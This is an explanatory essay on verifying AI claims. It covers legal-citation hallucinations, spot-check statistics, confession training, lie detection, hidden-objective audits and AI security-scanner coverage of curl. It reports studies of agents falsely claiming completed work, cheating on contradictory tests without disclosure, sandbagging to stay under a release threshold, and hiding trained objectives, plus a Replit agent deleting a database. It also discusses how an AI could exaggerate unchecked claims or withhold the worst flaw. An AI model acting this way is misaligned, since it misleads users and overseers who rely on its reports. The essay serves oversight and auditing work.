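Legal citations are among the easiest claims to check because court records are outside the AI's control and often free to search. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. According to the legal-software vendor Vaquill, the database listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026 and 2,184 on 10 October, 1,492 of them in the United States. Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the cases involve people representing themselves.

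The total keeps rising, but new cases may be appearing more slowly. Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reports that the number of new cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Neither figure gives an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings contained AI-written citations or how many false citations went unnoticed. The cases also aren't a random sample, since they come to light when an opponent or a judge decides to check a citation.

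The check needed depends on the type of error. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* describes LawDistrict's analysis of 3,609 errors. In 53% of them, the cited case did not exist, which anyone can discover by searching for its name. Another 20% were false quotations, which a search of the opinion's text would expose. The remaining quarter or so misrepresented a real case, and someone has to read the opinion to catch those. A checker who only confirmed that each case existed would miss nearly half of the errors.

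An AI's claims still need checking even when it is connected to a database. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time.

### How often do agents claim work they haven't done?

In April 2025 the research group Transluce published an investigation of a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model, which had claimed to take actions it never took. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI later attributed these false claims to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful during training. In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a user's database and told him that it couldn't be recovered, but he tried anyway and recovered it.

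Smyth and colleagues have since measured how common such claims are. They gave twelve models five reviewing jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service, and asked them to report how they had done the work. All the files fitted into each model's working memory. The researchers counted a file as read if the model had received even one line unique to that file, but the agent still left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs.

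In 53% of those incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed that the review was complete, and in another 27% it didn't mention the gap. The combined share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file.

These rates probably overstate the problem in everyday work. Smyth and colleagues designed the jobs to demand thoroughness, because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. But Yang and colleagues also found many unsupported claims in ordinary programming sessions that developers had agreed to share. They compared 435 work reports with the logs, and 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the log contradicted or didn't support.

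A third study, *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026), examined 1,730 failed attempts at simulated customer-service tasks. In 36% of them, the agent claimed success at the end, for example by saying it had processed a refund when it hadn't. In 44% it acknowledged that it had not finished, and the rest were ambiguous. The 36% is a share of failed attempts only, so its closeness to Yang and colleagues' 37% is a coincidence.

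Claims of success deserve more checking than admissions of failure. *AgentSWE* (2026), which has coding agents build and improve other agents, found nine final reports that conflicted with the records, and all nine claimed completion. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for the output of a file that differed from every version it had run. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with the records.

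### What can 60 checks show?

If a share q of an AI's claims are false and someone checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false claim is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. The table applies if checking a false claim always reveals that it is false.

| Share of claims that are false | Chance that 60 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | over 99.9% | 14 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
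| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 |

Spot-checks measure frequent unreliability well but often miss rare falsehoods. A few checks will usually expose an AI that exaggerates one claim in five. But if an AI tells the truth 999 times and then lies about whether it left a security hole open, 60 checks will usually miss the lie, which may do more damage than all the exaggerations.

The same formula gives an upper limit on the rate of false claims when a random sample turns up none. If 60 random checks find nothing false, the true rate could still be nearly 5%, because at that rate about one such sample in 20 would be clean. Dividing 3 by the number of checks approximates this limit. The exact formula is better for small samples, and it puts the limit for *AgentSWE*'s 21 uncontradicted admissions at about 13%.

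Careless checks weaken the result further. If the checker recognises only half of the false claims, a 5% rate of false claims looks like 2.5%, and the chance of finding at least one in 60 checks drops from 95% to 78%.

False claims also tend to cluster. The accuracy scores Yang and colleagues published for their detection software imply that about a fifth of the claims they scored were unfaithful. If these had been scattered evenly, well over half of the reports would have contained at least one, but only 37% did. To estimate an overall rate, it is therefore better to check one claim from each of 60 reports than six from each of ten. It also makes sense to read the rest of a report after finding one bad claim in it, since 100 of the 162 affected reports contained more than one.

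AI can save the checker time here, as it did with Elastic's bug reports. FaithDetector, software by Yang and colleagues, uses GPT-6 Astra to compare every claim in a report with the log. It flagged 87% of the unfaithful claims and about 2% of the faithful ones. Given just a one-sentence request, the same model flagged only 60% of the unfaithful claims. Suppose one claim in a batch of 1,000 is false. At these rates, FaithDetector would flag about 23 claims, and a person who checked only those would have an 87% chance of finding the false one, compared with 6% if they checked 60 claims at random.

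That calculation is optimistic for serious lies. The 87% comes mostly from cases of ordinary overstatement, and a claim an AI had carefully disguised could be much harder to flag. Yang and colleagues also warn that their labels may share errors with the detector. Checking a random sample of the claims that the detector passed would give some idea of what it misses.

### Which claims should the checker pick?

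The arithmetic holds only if every claim has the same chance of being checked. If people check whatever looks odd, they may find more errors per hour, but they learn little about the claims that look fine. If they check the examples the AI offers, they learn even less.

The AI also shouldn't be able to predict which claims will be checked. If it can predict that someone will look at the test results, it can take care over those and exaggerate everything else. The checker should therefore draw the sample after receiving the report, when the AI can no longer change the claims or the work. The checker doesn't need to hide that checks happen, and announcing them may even help if the AI has something to lose.

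Suppose an AI gains one point when a false claim of completion passes and loses nine when someone catches it. Lying then lowers its average score once the chance of being caught exceeds 10%. If the AI simply gains nothing when caught, lying still raises its average score at any rate of checking below 100%. A user's check usually carries no further penalty, because the model doesn't learn from it. Developers are better placed to deter false claims, since they can check random claims during training and lower the reward for false ones.

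OpenAI tried something similar after o3 by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. Even so, the later GPT-5.6 models claimed to have completed 48% of the reviews they left incomplete for Smyth and colleagues. It isn't clear whether the training was too narrow or other rewards outweighed it.

Choosing what to check can also change what the speaker has reason to say. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) analyses a speaker who wants a listener to grant a request. Whether the request is justified depends on two facts that only the speaker knows, and the listener can check at most one. The listener sets rules in advance for what the speaker may say, which fact to check in response, and when to accept.

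Suppose an agent has worked on two components of a program, and the user should accept the work if the percentages completed add up to at least 100%. All combinations of percentages are equally likely. If the user always checks the first component and accepts the work when that component is at least half finished, the decision is wrong 25% of the time, and nothing the agent says about the second component affects it. If the user instead asks which component is further along, checks that one, and accepts the work when it is at least two-thirds finished, the decision is wrong about 17% of the time. The agent wants its work accepted whether or not it deserves to be, but it has no reason to name the wrong component, because that could only lower its chances.

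The rule still accepts some bad work, such as one component 70% finished and the other 10%. It also assumes the work is already done. An agent that knew the rule beforehand could finish one component and neglect the other, so a random choice is safer when the agent can plan around the check.

Carroll and Egorov (2019), in *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification*, show that in theory a listener who can check only one fact, chosen at random in a suitable way, can often learn everything the speaker knows. This is impossible when each good result is worth strictly more to the speaker the better the other results are. Rewarding an agent only when the whole task looks finished comes close to that case, so partial credit for partial work might make its reports easier to keep honest through spot-checks.

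A user who only reads the evidence attached to a report lets the agent choose what gets checked. In a laboratory experiment based on Glazer and Rubinstein's work, Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2020, *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*) found that outcomes differed significantly depending on whether the sender or the receiver chose what was checked.

A checker can sample high-stakes claims at a higher rate than the rest. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 claims, 20 of which concern actions that could do serious harm, such as deleting data or switching off a security check, and one of those 20 is false. Sixty checks chosen at random from all 1,000 claims would have a 6% chance of including the false one. If the checker instead examines all 20 high-stakes claims and 40 of the other 980 at random, the false one is certain to be checked. The checker would still have about an 87% chance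 of finding at least one false claim among the other 980 if 5% of them were false.

The checker should judge the stakes from the task itself, because an AI could describe a dangerous step as routine. To estimate an overall error rate, they also have to weight each group's rate by its share of all the claims. If 4 of the 20 serious claims and 1 of the 40 ordinary ones prove false, the overall rate is about 3%, not the 8% obtained by pooling the samples (5 out of 60).

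### How far does a passed check reach?

If a random sample of claims checks out, that justifies confidence in the full set it was drawn from, and in similar claims made under similar incentives. In Smyth and colleagues' experiment, the same model could behave very differently from one reviewing job to the next. The Redwood Research essay describes overselling as mostly a problem on larger, harder tasks whose results are hard to check with a program. Sixty accurate reports about small bug fixes are therefore weak evidence that a report on a month-long project is accurate, and even weaker evidence for claims about things that leave no record.

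An agent's incentives can change while its task stays the same. It may report test results accurately when nothing depends on them and misreport them when a failure would mean starting again. A checker who wants to rely on reports made when a failure would mean starting again needs to sample those reports. The checker also needs a new sample for a new version of the model, because its training may have rewarded different things.

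## Can an AI's reports about itself be checked?

An AI that has changed a program's tests might report what it did ("I edited the test file") and why ("the old test was out of date"). The user can check the first statement by opening the file, but the AI could have made the same edit for a worse reason, such as making a broken program pass. A goal or reason may leave no record, so the user has to work out what other effects it would have and look for those.

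### How often do agents admit what they did?

Agents that knowingly break a rule mention it only some of the time. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), five models worked on programming tasks in which a test contradicted the specification. Agents cheated in 467 episodes, and in 97% of these they recognised the contradiction in their reasoning. They disclosed the cheating to the user at least partly in 259 episodes (55%), including some in which they mentioned the special behaviour without saying that it violated the specification. Disclosure varied widely between models.

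*Unfinished-Bench* (2026) examines the final reports of agents that broke rules in simulated workplaces. The six models with the most violations wrote 119 of these reports. They falsely claimed to have complied in 49 and disclosed the violation in only 24. The other six models, which had fewer violations, disclosed theirs in most runs.

In another 44 of the 119 reports, the agent described what it had done without calling it a violation. A reader who knows the rule can use such a description as easily as an explicit admission.

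### What are an admission and a denial worth?

Suppose an AI breaks an instruction in 100 of 1,000 tasks and admits it in half of those cases. It also falsely confesses to a fault in 2% of the other 900 tasks.

| | AI admits a fault | AI denies a fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| No fault | 18 | 882 | 900 |
| All tasks | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

Before the AI reports anything, the chance of a fault in any one task is 10%. By Bayes' rule, an admission raises that chance to (0.1 × 0.5)/(0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.02), or about 74%. A denial only halves it, to (0.1 × 0.5)/(0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.98), or about 5%.

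Checking all 68 admissions at the earlier invented price of $400 each costs $27,200, or $544 for each of the 50 faults confirmed. Finding the other 50 faults would mean checking all 932 denials, at about $7,500 per fault. The real difference is probably larger, because an admission points to one fault, while checking a denial means searching the whole task.

Denials are even less reassuring if the AI hides its worst faults. Suppose 10 of the 100 faults are serious, and the AI denies all of them but admits 50 of the other 90. A denial then slightly raises the chance of a serious fault, from 1% to 10 out of 932, or 1.07%.

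### What if the AI confesses to something it didn't do?

Some models confess falsely quite often. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) asked Meta's Llama 3.3 70B about four bad habits that nobody had trained into it, such as inventing citations. It confessed on 17.5–20% of the questions about each habit. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models confessed at most 2.5% of the time.

If the AI in the example falsely admitted a fault in 20% of its faultless tasks, 22% of its admissions would be true, still well above the 8% break-even rate used earlier. But if it also committed a fault in only 1% of tasks, about 2.5% of its admissions would be true, and following them up would lose money.

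Cooney and colleagues also compared ordinary Llama with a version that other researchers had trained to pursue a hidden objective. Both versions answered yes to "Do you have a hidden objective?" and no to "Do you have a secret objective?" Since the answers were the same with or without the hidden objective, they are not evidence for or against it. The trained version also claimed to have a secret objective of taking over the world, though nobody had given it that objective.

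One check can usually expose an AI's false confession about its conduct. If it says it deleted a file and the file is still there, the confession is false. A false confession about a goal is harder to disprove, because failing to find any sign of the goal doesn't show that it is absent. A checker can at least estimate how often a model confesses falsely by asking the model about things it certainly didn't do.

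These rates may change when a model is retrained. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small model 20 times on an arithmetic puzzle, rewarding only correct solutions. The 20 versions had similar success rates, between 34% and 49%, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. When the researchers changed only how the computer grouped its calculations, which alters tiny rounding errors, the share ranged from 19% to 85%.

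In the invented example, a denial would leave a 7.7% chance of a fault if the AI admitted 26% of its faults, but only 1.1% if it admitted 90%. A developer who measured one version and released another could badly misjudge the released version's denials. Feng and colleagues' main experiments used very small models, but they also saw large swings in a model with 32 billion parameters, about 20 times the size. Their training did not target admissions. They found that the use of a stock phrase was far more stable when training specified exactly when to use it, so rewarding admissions directly might make those more stable too.

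### Training models to confess

Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a confession when asked for one after it answers. In the confession, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements. A separate model scores the confession for honesty alone, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheats can therefore keep the reward for cheating and earn another by admitting it.

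Barak and colleagues explain why they expect a model that can fool the judge of its answers to tell the truth in its confessions, even though it might be able to fool the judge of those too. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance. The model then earns more reward on average by using the trick. In its confession, it can deny the trick, with perhaps a 50% chance of being believed, or show exactly how it worked. Confessing earns more reward on average as long as the judge can verify a true confession more than half the time, which should be easy once the model has pointed to the evidence.

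An experiment with the word-count task described earlier supports this. OpenAI used the same weak judge for answers and confessions. As training went on, the model fooled the judge more often with its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly all of its failures.

The argument is weaker for faults the model leaves out. The model could confess to a minor fault and omit a worse one. The judge would confirm the minor fault, but it would have to examine the whole answer again to discover the omission, which is the task it was bad at.

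In OpenAI's tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This headline result is easy to misread because the percentage is of all cases, including those where the model followed its instructions. If the model misbehaved in half of the cases, it would have left about 9% of its misconduct unconfessed. If it misbehaved in only a tenth, it would have left 44% unconfessed.

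According to OpenAI, almost all of the missed confessions happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. That is reassuring about the model's honesty, but the user still doesn't hear about the fault.

In their January 2026 follow-up, Barak and colleagues compared a model before and after a newer round of confession training. When it had misbehaved, the trained model was much more likely to admit failing an instruction and less likely to say it was unsure. Training changed its reports little when it had behaved well, so it doesn't seem to have led to many more false admissions.

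One test, on sandbagging (doing badly on purpose), seemed to show the opposite. The model had read that its developers wouldn't release it if it scored above 50%. In most of the missed cases, it admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't say it was trying to stay below the limit.

Confessions also follow a fixed form, so a model may answer every question honestly without mentioning a problem nobody thought to ask about. Its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, can reveal such problems. In early comparisons, automated monitors often did better when they read the chain of thought than when they read the confession, although some tests suited confessions poorly. OpenAI described confession training as a proof of concept that it had not yet carried out at large scale.

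### Can honesty training reach hidden goals?

Training a model to admit small errors may also make it more open about serious things, such as hidden objectives. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained models to make factual errors and then admit them. In sabotage tasks, these models became more likely to confess their hidden objectives, even when their instructions pressured them not to.

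Wang and colleagues tried a wider range of methods in five settings, some of which have already appeared here.

| Setting | What the model misreports | Why it does so |
|---|---|---|
| MASK | Facts it knows | Its assigned role favours a lie |
| Harm Pressure | Answers to multiple-choice questions | The user hints at a harmful purpose |
| Password Lock | Solutions to mathematics problems | Training taught it to do badly without a password |
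| Secret Side Constraint | A coded instruction that it can follow | Training taught it to deny knowing about the instruction |
| Hidden goal | Its aim of exploiting the systems that score AI answers | Training taught it to hide the aim |

No method was allowed to use labelled examples of honest and dishonest answers from these settings, because an auditor looking for an unknown goal wouldn't have any. The methods could still learn from unrelated material.

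The best single method was fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples. Wang and colleagues wrote thousands of harmful instructions, such as telling an AI mechanic to play down dangerous brake faults, and trained models on replies that admitted to the instructions or to an earlier lie. This raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%. Adding a prompt that announced an "honest-only" mode raised it to 65%.

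Scores varied widely around the average. The combined method reached about 80% or more in three settings, but the hidden goal was much harder to bring out, with fine-tuning achieving 36% and prompting only 10%. Wang and colleagues don't know what score a perfectly honest version of the model would get, because they doubt its self-knowledge.

They also tested lie detection, mostly by showing a model a transcript of its own answer and asking whether the answer contained falsehoods. They scored detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest answer. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The original models scored 0.82 on average, even though three of the five had learned to lie, and the fine-tuned models scored 0.88 with the best prompt.

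A user can't tell from an AUROC of 0.88 how many flagged answers are lies, because that depends on how common lies are. On ordinary requests, most of the detectors flagged about 5% of answers, some of which did contain errors. Suppose that 1% of answers are lies and that a detector flags 80% of the lies and 5% of the honest answers. In 1,000 answers it would flag about 58, of which 8 (14%) would be lies. A flag could then justify checking an answer, but not accusing the AI of lying. Wang and colleagues think, with substantial uncertainty, that many of their detectors may be borderline useful for searching large collections of transcripts.

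Cooney and colleagues are more pessimistic about using lie detectors to establish what a model believes. They trained 13 models that reveal a secret in their reasoning and deny it in their answers. Three detectors that used the models' internal activity or word probabilities were right between 50% and 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A judge that read the reasoning reached 82%, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the lie. Cooney and colleagues also doubt that many "lying" models from earlier experiments were lying. A model trained to deny something may have learned to deny it automatically, or come to believe the denial.

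An auditor who can check a model's confessions about its goal by other means may not need an unusually honest model, and could instead ask several times. Wang and colleagues found that four attempts with a good prompt produced at least one honest answer about the hidden goal roughly as often as one attempt with their best method. However, asking repeatedly also produces more false confessions. If each answer has an independent 5% chance of containing one, four answers have about a 19% chance of containing at least one.

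### Turning a suspicion into a test

The model with the hidden goal, which added chocolate to unsuitable recipes, came from an earlier exercise described in Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025). The researchers taught Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, that the scoring systems had 52 flaws, all of them invented, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. At first the model readily admitted that it wanted high scores, so they also trained it to hide this.

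The exercise shows how behaviour can provide evidence of a goal. The model also exploited the other five flaws, as we would expect if it had the goal of getting high scores. If it had only learned 47 separate habits, they would not have led it to exploit those five.

Four teams of auditors then investigated the model without knowing how Anthropic had trained it. They noticed oddities such as chocolate in a sushi recipe, which the model said added depth of flavour. It rated its own sycophancy 8.5 out of 10 when they asked. When they wrote the beginning of its answer as though it were making private notes, it sometimes revealed that it was avoiding any mention of the scoring systems.

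These statements weren't proof, because the model could have been playing along or making things up. But they gave the auditors something to look for in the training data. Three of the four teams could search a sample of that data. All three found the few documents that described the flaws, and all three correctly explained the model's behaviour. The documents were independent evidence because the model couldn't have altered them. The fourth team had no access to the data and failed to explain the behaviour.

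The fastest team used a tool for identifying concepts in the model's internal activity, and found the documents after 90 minutes of work by one researcher. Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the data for similar text worked just as well. The tool was more useful when the only clue was a chocolate omelette recipe the model had written. Searching for the recipe turned up other recipes, but the tool showed that concepts related to the scoring flaws were active as the model wrote. By switching these concepts on and off, the researchers established that they caused the model to include chocolate. The reason for a model's behavior can therefore leave a trace inside the model, but only someone with access to its internal workings can look for it.

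Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from four teams and notes that a few documents may not neatly explain a real model's problem.

*Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a way to get better leads from the model. Researchers train many copies of a model, each with a different known behaviour, then train one small add-on that makes any copy describe its own behaviour. They hold some copies back for testing and can mark each description right or wrong because they chose the behaviours. An auditor with an unfamiliar model doesn't know its behaviours in advance and would still need to test whatever the model described.

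### Can a model predict its own behaviour?

An AI may also report a disposition, such as "I wouldn't abandon a correct answer because a user disagreed." No record exists yet to check this claim against, but testers can create one by putting the AI in that situation many times.

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared models' predictions of their own behaviour with how they behaved, using nine sets of tests and twelve model configurations, some of which were the same model with and without reasoning. For example, Blandfort and Pawar measured how often a model abandoned correct answers in each of several school and university subjects, and asked it to predict these rates. The correlation between prediction and behaviour was 0.04, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions. But when Blandfort and Pawar showed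 them the same questions and asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead of about themselves, the answers predicted each model's behaviour just as well (0.28).

The models seem to have been describing AI assistants in general, with a bias in their own favour. They estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour to be about 15 percentage points lower than a generic AI agent's. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, found a similarly weak link between questionnaire answers and people's ratings of what the models wrote (0.09). Wordiness was the partial exception, at 0.40.

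A model could give such answers sincerely, so making it more honest wouldn't necessarily make its predictions more accurate. Testing a model is a better way to learn how it will behave than asking it. In Blandfort and Pawar's experiments, even the average measured behaviour of other models was a better guide to a model's behaviour, with a correlation of 0.53, than any of the model's own predictions.

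## What does it mean when an AI reports no problems?

A checker can test only what an AI reports. If an AI reports 10 flaws and all 10 prove real, the checker still can't tell whether the program contained 10 flaws or 50. Coverage multiplies everything else in the earlier formula for the value of findings, so an AI with 20% coverage gives even a perfect checker only a fifth of the value that full coverage would.

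When an AI reports no problems, the checker has no finding to test. The program may have no flaws, or it may have flaws that the AI was unable to find, stopped looking for too soon, judged too minor to mention, or withheld.

### What did the earlier scans of curl miss?

In his October 2026 post *A curl audit by Aisle*, Stenberg credited the security company AISLE with finding 35 published vulnerabilities in curl in about a year, more than any other group or person had ever found. AISLE found many of these after other AI tools had found little or nothing.

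In May, the first Mythos scan had led to one confirmed vulnerability. Stenberg quoted parts of the scan's report on daniel.haxx.se, including the line "Zero memory-safety vulnerabilities found". The report listed all three versions of HTTP among the areas covered. In June, curl fixed a use-after-free error, which is a type of memory-safety error, in its handling of HTTP/2. curl's *CVE-2026-10536* lists every version from 7.88.0 to 8.20.0 as affected, so the error was almost certainly in the code that Mythos scanned. The flaw was minor and required a very rarely used option, but the report's claim that there were no memory-safety vulnerabilities was wrong.

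On 24 August, Stenberg posted that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that Codex Security, OpenAI's scanner, showed an empty list. Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, writes that AISLE then ran its own system on curl and had 29 reports by the following day. The curl team soon accepted six of them as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. AISLE says one of the others was a false positive and the rest were valid minor bugs.

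AISLE sells code audits, so these are a vendor's claims about its own product. AISLE also dates the first Mythos scan to June, which is a month too late. But the main point can be checked in the public records of curl (2026), which credit Fort with finding the flaws and trace three of them to versions 7.45.0, 7.46.0 and 7.71.0. Those three had been in dozens of releases, so they were there when the other scanners found nothing.

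The same history shows that AISLE's coverage was incomplete too. The counts below come from AISLE, and they add up to Stenberg's 35.

| When curl published the flaws | Vulnerabilities found by AISLE |
|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | 5 |
| June 2026 | 6 |
| September 2026 | 6 |
| October 2026 | 18 |

AISLE says its August scan analyzed the full codebase. That scan missed about three times as many vulnerabilities as it found, unless most of the 18 flaws published in October were only a few weeks old. The scan also didn't report the high-severity flaw that Anthropic's OSS Scanner found in mid-September. After AISLE's audit, OSS Scanner found the five low-severity vulnerabilities that the curl team confirmed in November.

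Fort's "six to zero" summary of the August comparison doesn't establish which tool has the best coverage. It counts flaws that AISLE found and the others missed, but not the reverse, and a company is much more likely to publish such a comparison when it wins. The tools also searched at different times, the later ones after the team had fixed what earlier ones found. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, estimated that AI tools had led to a dozen or more published vulnerabilities before Mythos first scanned the code. An empty list can also reflect a high threshold for reporting. Stenberg suspected that the May scan used a high threshold, because hardly any of the ordinary bugs it listed were false alarms.

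The later releases give a rough upper limit on the share of vulnerabilities that the May scan found. curl fixed 18 vulnerabilities in June and ten in September, and *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) announced 22 more for October. If even half of those 50 were in the code in May, Mythos had reported about one in 25 of the vulnerabilities present. Any flaws that nobody has found yet would make that share smaller.

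### How reassuring is a clean report?

In Heelan's tests, o3 gave a clean report in 66 of 100 runs on code with a real flaw, which shows how little such a report can mean. Suppose it would also give a clean report on flawless code 72% of the time, which roughly fits the number of false alarms in the tests. If the chance of a flaw was 10% beforehand, a clean report lowers it to (0.1 × 0.66)/(0.1 × 0.66 + 0.9 × 0.72), or about 9%. If o3 instead gave a clean report on flawed code only 5% of the time, the chance would fall below 1%.

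A clean report is better evidence against many flaws than against one. If a program contains ten flaws and an AI has an independent 50% chance of finding each, it will miss all ten in only about one scan in 1,000. So a clean report from such an AI is a good reason to think the program doesn't contain many flaws of the kinds the AI often finds. The program could still easily contain one flaw of a kind the AI rarely finds.

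Anyone who wants to interpret a clean report therefore needs an estimate of the AI's coverage.

### Planting known flaws

The most direct method is to plant flaws in a program and count how many the AI reports. DARPA's contest worked this way. Stenberg's *AIxCC curl details* explains that curl was one of the programs the organisers used. Together, the systems found 86% of the planted flaws.

A planting test also gives an estimate of how many real flaws remain. Suppose a tester plants 40 flaws and the AI finds 30, a coverage of 75%. If it also finds 12 real flaws, the program probably contained about 12/0.75, or 16, so about four remain. The estimate is rough because 40 is a small sample. The AI's true coverage of such flaws could plausibly be from 60% to 86%, which would put the number of real flaws between 14 and 20.

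All of this assumes that the planted flaws are as hard to find as the real ones. If the AI finds 75% of the planted flaws but only 40% of the real ones, then its 12 real findings are out of 30, and 18 remain unfound instead of four. The DARPA flaws were probably so easy to find that we can't learn much about curl from them. An ordinary fuzzer could trigger over half of them under good conditions. But curl's developers have fuzzed their code for years, so most of the flaws still in it are ones that fuzzing doesn't reach.

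Flaws that programmers made by accident are a better test. curl's records list the versions that introduced and fixed each vulnerability, so a tester could run a scanner on an old version and count how many of the flaws discovered later it reports. A model trained after curl published those flaws might have memorized them, as Anthropic feared with the old Firefox vulnerabilities. To avoid this, a project could run its scanners on the unfixed code whenever it confirms a new vulnerability, before publishing any details. Even this test would probably overstate coverage, because it uses only flaws that somebody has found.

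### Comparing two searches

A second method estimates how many flaws remain unseen from the overlap between two searches of the same code. Suppose one search finds 20 real flaws, another finds 15, and 10 flaws are on both lists. The second search found 10 of the first search's 20, which suggests it found about half of all the flaws in the program. If its 15 flaws are half of the total, there are about 30 in all. Together, the two searches found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different flaws, so about five remain unseen.

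In general, the estimated total is the first count multiplied by the second and divided by the overlap. (Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next.)

The estimate assumes the second search is no better at finding the flaws on the first list than at finding the rest. If both searches miss the same kind of flaw, the estimate is too low. Suppose the program also contains 20 flaws that appear only in an unusual configuration that neither search examines. The two lists don't change, so the estimate is still 30, but the true total is 50, and 25 flaws remain undiscovered instead of five.

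The estimate can be just as wrong when each search has some chance of finding any given flaw. Suppose a program has 20 easy flaws and 40 hard ones, and each search independently finds 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. The table gives the average results.

| | Easy flaws | Hard flaws | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the program | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Found by each search | 18 | 4 | 22 |
| Found by both searches | 16.2 | 0.4 | 16.6 |

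The two searches together find about 27 different flaws and miss about 33, nearly all of them hard. The formula puts the total at 22 × 22/16.6, or about 29, which would leave only two still to find.

AI models are prone to this problem because they tend to make the same errors. In the extreme case, two people run the same tool on the same code, get almost the same list of flaws, and conclude that they have found nearly all of them. The duplicate reports reaching the Linux kernel's security list could suggest that the kernel has few flaws left, when perhaps it only has few left that common tools can find. It is therefore better to compare searches that use different methods, and to treat the result as a minimum.

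The estimate can also be too high. If two searches are designed to cover different places, their lists will hardly overlap even if together they have found nearly everything. False findings that appear on only one list also raise the estimate, so the checker should count only confirmed flaws.

curl's history can't supply an overlap estimate, because the team fixes the flaws from one scan before the next one starts. A project that wants an estimate has to run both searches on the same version and wait for both lists before fixing anything. It also needs some overlap. With an empty list on one side, as in August, the formula divides zero by zero.

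### Missing a flaw and withholding one

An AI may leave out a flaw because it missed it or because it found it and chose not to report it. Nothing in curl's history suggests that an AI chose to leave out a flaw. Limited ability, limited effort and a high threshold for reporting are enough to explain the empty lists.

A deliberate omission can do far more damage because the AI can choose to leave out the flaw that matters most. Suppose a program has 20 flaws. Finding the worst one in time is worth $100,000 and finding each of the others is worth $1,000, for a total of $119,000. The table compares three AIs that never report a false flaw.

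| What the AI leaves out | Coverage by count | Average value of the flaws it reports | Coverage by value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flaw at random | 95% | $113,050 | 95% |
| The worst flaw | 95% | $19,000 | 16% |
| Half of the flaws at random | 50% | $59,500 | 50% |

The first two AIs both report 19 flaws, and all 19 prove real. A checker who compared only hit rates and coverage by count would rate them equally. The checker would also prefer the AI that withholds the worst flaw to the one that misses half the flaws at random, although the one that misses half is worth three times as much.

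A planting test should therefore measure coverage of serious flaws separately, which requires planting many of them. If a tester plants five and the AI reports them all, its true coverage of serious flaws could still be as low as 55%. By the arithmetic used earlier for spot-checks, the AI would need to catch 59 in a row for the tester to be reasonably sure that coverage was at least 95%.

Planting flaws also measures what an AI reports when it has no reason to hide anything, or when it suspects a test. An AI that recognises planted flaws could report all of them and still withhold a real one. To detect this, the planted flaws would have to look real, and the AI would need as much reason to hide them as to hide real ones.

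If two copies of an AI both withhold the same flaw, it appears on neither list and doesn't affect the overlap estimate. Another source with no reason to hide the flaw might report it, revealing that one omission, but the checker still wouldn't know whether the AI had missed the flaw or withheld it.

### When does silence count against the speaker?

In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom studied sellers who can withhold information about a product's quality but can't lie about it, because buyers can verify whatever they reveal. They showed that buyers can lead sellers to reveal everything by assuming the worst about any information a seller withholds.

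Suppose programmers take a test and receive a score from 1 to 10, with every score equally common. They can show clients the official result or stay silent, and clients pay more for a higher expected score. If clients assumed that silent programmers had the average score of 5.5, everyone with 6 or more would earn more by showing their result. The average among the silent would then be 3, so programmers with 4 or 5 would show theirs too. That would lower the average to 2, so those with a 3 would show their results, followed by those with a 2. Only programmers who scored 1 would have no reason to show their results, so clients can treat silence as a score of 1.

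The argument holds only if the client knows that every programmer has a result. In 1985 Ronald Dye examined the case where investors can't tell whether a company's manager has received some piece of information. A manager with bad news can then stay silent and pass for one who has no news.

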